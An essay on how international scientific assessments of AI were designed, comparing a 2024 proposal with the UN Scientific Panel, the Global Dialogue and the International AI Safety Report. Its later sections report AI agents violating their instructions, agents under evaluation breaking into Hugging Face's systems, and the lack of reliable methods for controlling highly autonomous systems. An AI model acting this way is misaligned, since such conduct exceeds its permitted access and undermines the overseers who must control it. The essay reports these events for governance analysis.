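One international report on the science of advanced AI's risks already existed. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it, and an interim version came out in May 2024. Pouget and colleagues considered it the most significant step so far, but it left out AI's benefits and simpler systems such as facial recognition. Only a few dozen countries had taken part, most of them rich, and the mandate was for one year. Diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact were also discussing a UN panel.

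An ideal assessment would cover every important issue, appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards and win governments' trust. The authors doubted that any single organisation could do all this, because each aim makes another harder to achieve.

A report that covers only the dangers of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including many poor countries as well as China and France. A report that also covers benefits and everyday systems takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about. The United States and the United Kingdom might also complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

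Speed makes scientific standards harder to maintain. Important AI research often appears without peer review, and companies keep much of the best data to themselves. An up-to-date report has to use such sources and check them carefully, which requires skilled scientists who are free to use their own judgement. But governments are more likely to accept findings they have helped write, even though their involvement slows the work and can weaken the text, especially where scientists have to estimate likelihoods.

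### The IPCC as a model for the UN

Cleeland and her co-authors took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their main model for the UN report. The IPCC's scientists form working groups, assess the peer-reviewed literature and write a long report. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process usually takes five to seven years.

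If scientists on a similar AI panel wrote that a certain kind of system "will probably" help criminals attack power grids, a country whose companies sell such systems might ask for "could" instead. The delegates would argue until they found wording that every government accepted and the scientists still considered accurate. The sentence might end up weaker and be published late, but the country could not easily dismiss it afterwards. Pouget and colleagues also valued the negotiation itself, because the officials go on to make policy at home and meet again in other international forums.

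They were frank about the problems with this model. Later bodies of the same kind had failed to gain the IPCC's standing, and the IPCC had itself become more politicised. Critics had accused it of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The authors conceded that copying it might be too ambitious, and described two looser alternatives:

- The UN-linked platform on biodiversity, IPBES, also asks governments to approve its summaries, but usually in less detail. It sets up working groups as needed and accepts a wider range of sources, including indigenous knowledge. This flexibility has made its work less consistent.
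- The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but not approve them. The authors thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

These doubts considerably weaken the case for the IPCC model. If governments find it hard to agree on summaries of climate science after decades of practice, they are unlikely to find it easier with AI, where a single sentence may affect a valuable industry. The proposal makes sense only if another report supplies timely science while the UN negotiates.

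### The faster report and its possible hosts

The other report would continue the UK-led work. A group of independent academics would control the text and publish at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The report needed a permanent host, so the authors compared three candidates: the emerging network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council (a non-governmental body of scientific organisations). "Robustness" in the table means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

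| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes had close contact with AI companies, but few countries had one, and it was unclear whether China would join the network. The OECD had long experience of annual expert reports but a reputation as a club of rich nations. The Science Council had the widest membership but often had to raise money project by project. Cleeland and her co-authors called their ratings initial indications and did not choose a winner. They said the UK might have to carry on until somebody took over.

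They advised against also giving the UN this report, because they thought it would struggle to match a specialist body's technical depth. But they said that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

The two reports would need some connection. The UN could use a memorandum of understanding, for instance, to formally request the annual report as a source for its own work. The two organisations could also hold joint events, share advisers or give each other observer status. If the ties became too close, a dispute at the UN might delay the scientists or put pressure on them to change their findings. If the UN relied on this one source, countries that felt excluded from it might reject the UN report too. Cleeland and her co-authors also pointed out that good work can be influential without any formal link, as the British government's Stern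 Review on the economics of climate change was after 2006.

### What the UN created

Drafts of the Compact had already proposed a UN panel before the paper was published. When states adopted the Compact in September 2024, they agreed to set up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that followed (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*). The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025.

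The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Each year they write one report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also issue shorter briefs. Their work does not cover military uses of AI. The co-chairs update member states and hear their views up to twice a year, but the resolution does not provide for governments to review drafts or approve the text.

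The UN therefore followed the paper's advice on breadth but not its main point, the role of governments. States have even less of a role in drafting than they do at UNSCEAR, a model the authors had considered too light. The panel is also meant to be broad, fast and independent, a combination that Pouget and colleagues had warned could produce "a muddled outcome".

Oweke (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes how states came to this choice. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke is describing his own side's position, but his account suggests that an IPCC-style process had little chance, because even the countries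 that wanted a larger role for governments were asking for much less than line-by-line approval.

Some of the paper's contributors kept looking for a compromise. Robert Trager, who had helped convene the 2024 workshop, co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from May 2025, recommended an advisory council of 40 states to review the panel's reports. The UN did not adopt it.

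In 2025, according to Digital Watch, the Simon Institute also made recommendations on the design of the panel and the Global Dialogue, ran workshops to support the negotiations and wrote a report on how to structure the two bodies. Digital Watch does not describe the recommendations or name their authors, so there is no basis for attributing them to Cleeland. They may have differed from the 2024 paper, since the institute was by then responding to a draft resolution.

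### The panel's first reports

The panel first met in March 2026. It finished its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published it on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's abilities were advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also found that no reliable methods existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence was growing of AI agents violating their instructions. The panel declined to draw confident conclusions on some questions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how it will affect employment.

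A slow cycle would also be awkward because AI is changing quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the slower rate continued for five years, the shortest usual IPCC cycle, the length would double between eight and nine times (60 ÷ 7), making the tasks about 380 times as long. By the end of such a cycle, governments would be approving a summary of very different technology from the one the scientists had begun to study.

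The panel soon showed it could work faster than its annual timetable. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released a brief about the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. Pouget and colleagues had doubted that a UN body could give advanced AI such quick attention. The brief is some evidence against their view, though the panel issued it as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

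### The Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. The Dialogue cannot make rules, but its co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. States thus negotiate after the scientists have published, whereas in the IPCC they negotiate over the scientists' summary. This protects the report from political editing, but it also means a government can praise the panel's work in Geneva without accepting any particular finding.

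The consultation before the meeting gives some support to the paper's argument about scope. It drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A UN report covering only the dangers of advanced AI would probably have disappointed many of the states it was meant to persuade.

### The International AI Safety Report continues

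The UK-led report continued beyond its one-year mandate. Bengio's team published the first full edition, named the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and presented it at a summit in Paris the next month. The UK government says neither industry nor governments influenced its content. Another edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who also co-authored the 2024 paper.

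This is close to what Pouget and colleagues recommended, except that none of their three candidates became the host. The UK's AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat in 2026, an arrangement they had suggested as a stopgap. There is no evidence that their paper influenced the UK's decision to continue. Ng's name on the later edition doesn't show influence either, because she had worked on the report before the paper appeared.

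The links between the reports are mostly informal. The UN panel cites the Safety Report, and Bengio both chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The General Assembly's resolution does not mention the Safety Report or require an agreement of the kind suggested in the paper. Bengio's two roles make it easier to share knowledge, but they also make the paper's warning about relying on a single source more relevant.

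### Is the panel independent and legitimate?

The panel's supporters cite its membership and mandate. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts it with a recent G7 meeting where heads of state sat with technology executives while other countries looked on. All 193 UN member states had agreed to create the panel, and its experts come from every region. On this view, the way the scientists were selected makes their report legitimate, and governments do not need to approve each sentence.

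Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) are less satisfied in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they want proof that it is protected from capture. They also ask whether states can filter what it publishes. The published documents largely resolve this question, since the resolution has no approval step and the panel states that it had full discretion over the report's content.

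Their questions about money and private interests are harder to answer. The panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors but does not give the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. This matters because, according to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no donor can tie its money to a particular output.

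They also want the panel to explain how it handles disagreement. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The paper Cleeland co-wrote carries a similar notice. This is reasonable for a think-tank paper but less satisfactory for a body with a mandate to document scientific disagreements, because readers cannot tell which findings some of the experts rejected. Line-by-line approval would not necessarily help, as it tends to hide disputes in careful wording. Publishing minority views would be more useful, and the panel could do so without involving governments.

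They also complain that the report emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk while covering the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. In their 2024 paper, Cleeland and her co-authors had feared almost the reverse, that a purely scientific UN process would dilute the material on AI's risks. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects instead to the report's definition of AI, which he says leaves out the people who build and train it. Cleeland and her co-authors had expected a broad report to attract objections from several directions, but had hoped that governments would stand by it because they had helped to write it.

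The panel has some time to respond to its critics. It still has to settle many procedures that the resolution left open, and its next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. States that want more say over the panel's reports could ask for it then.
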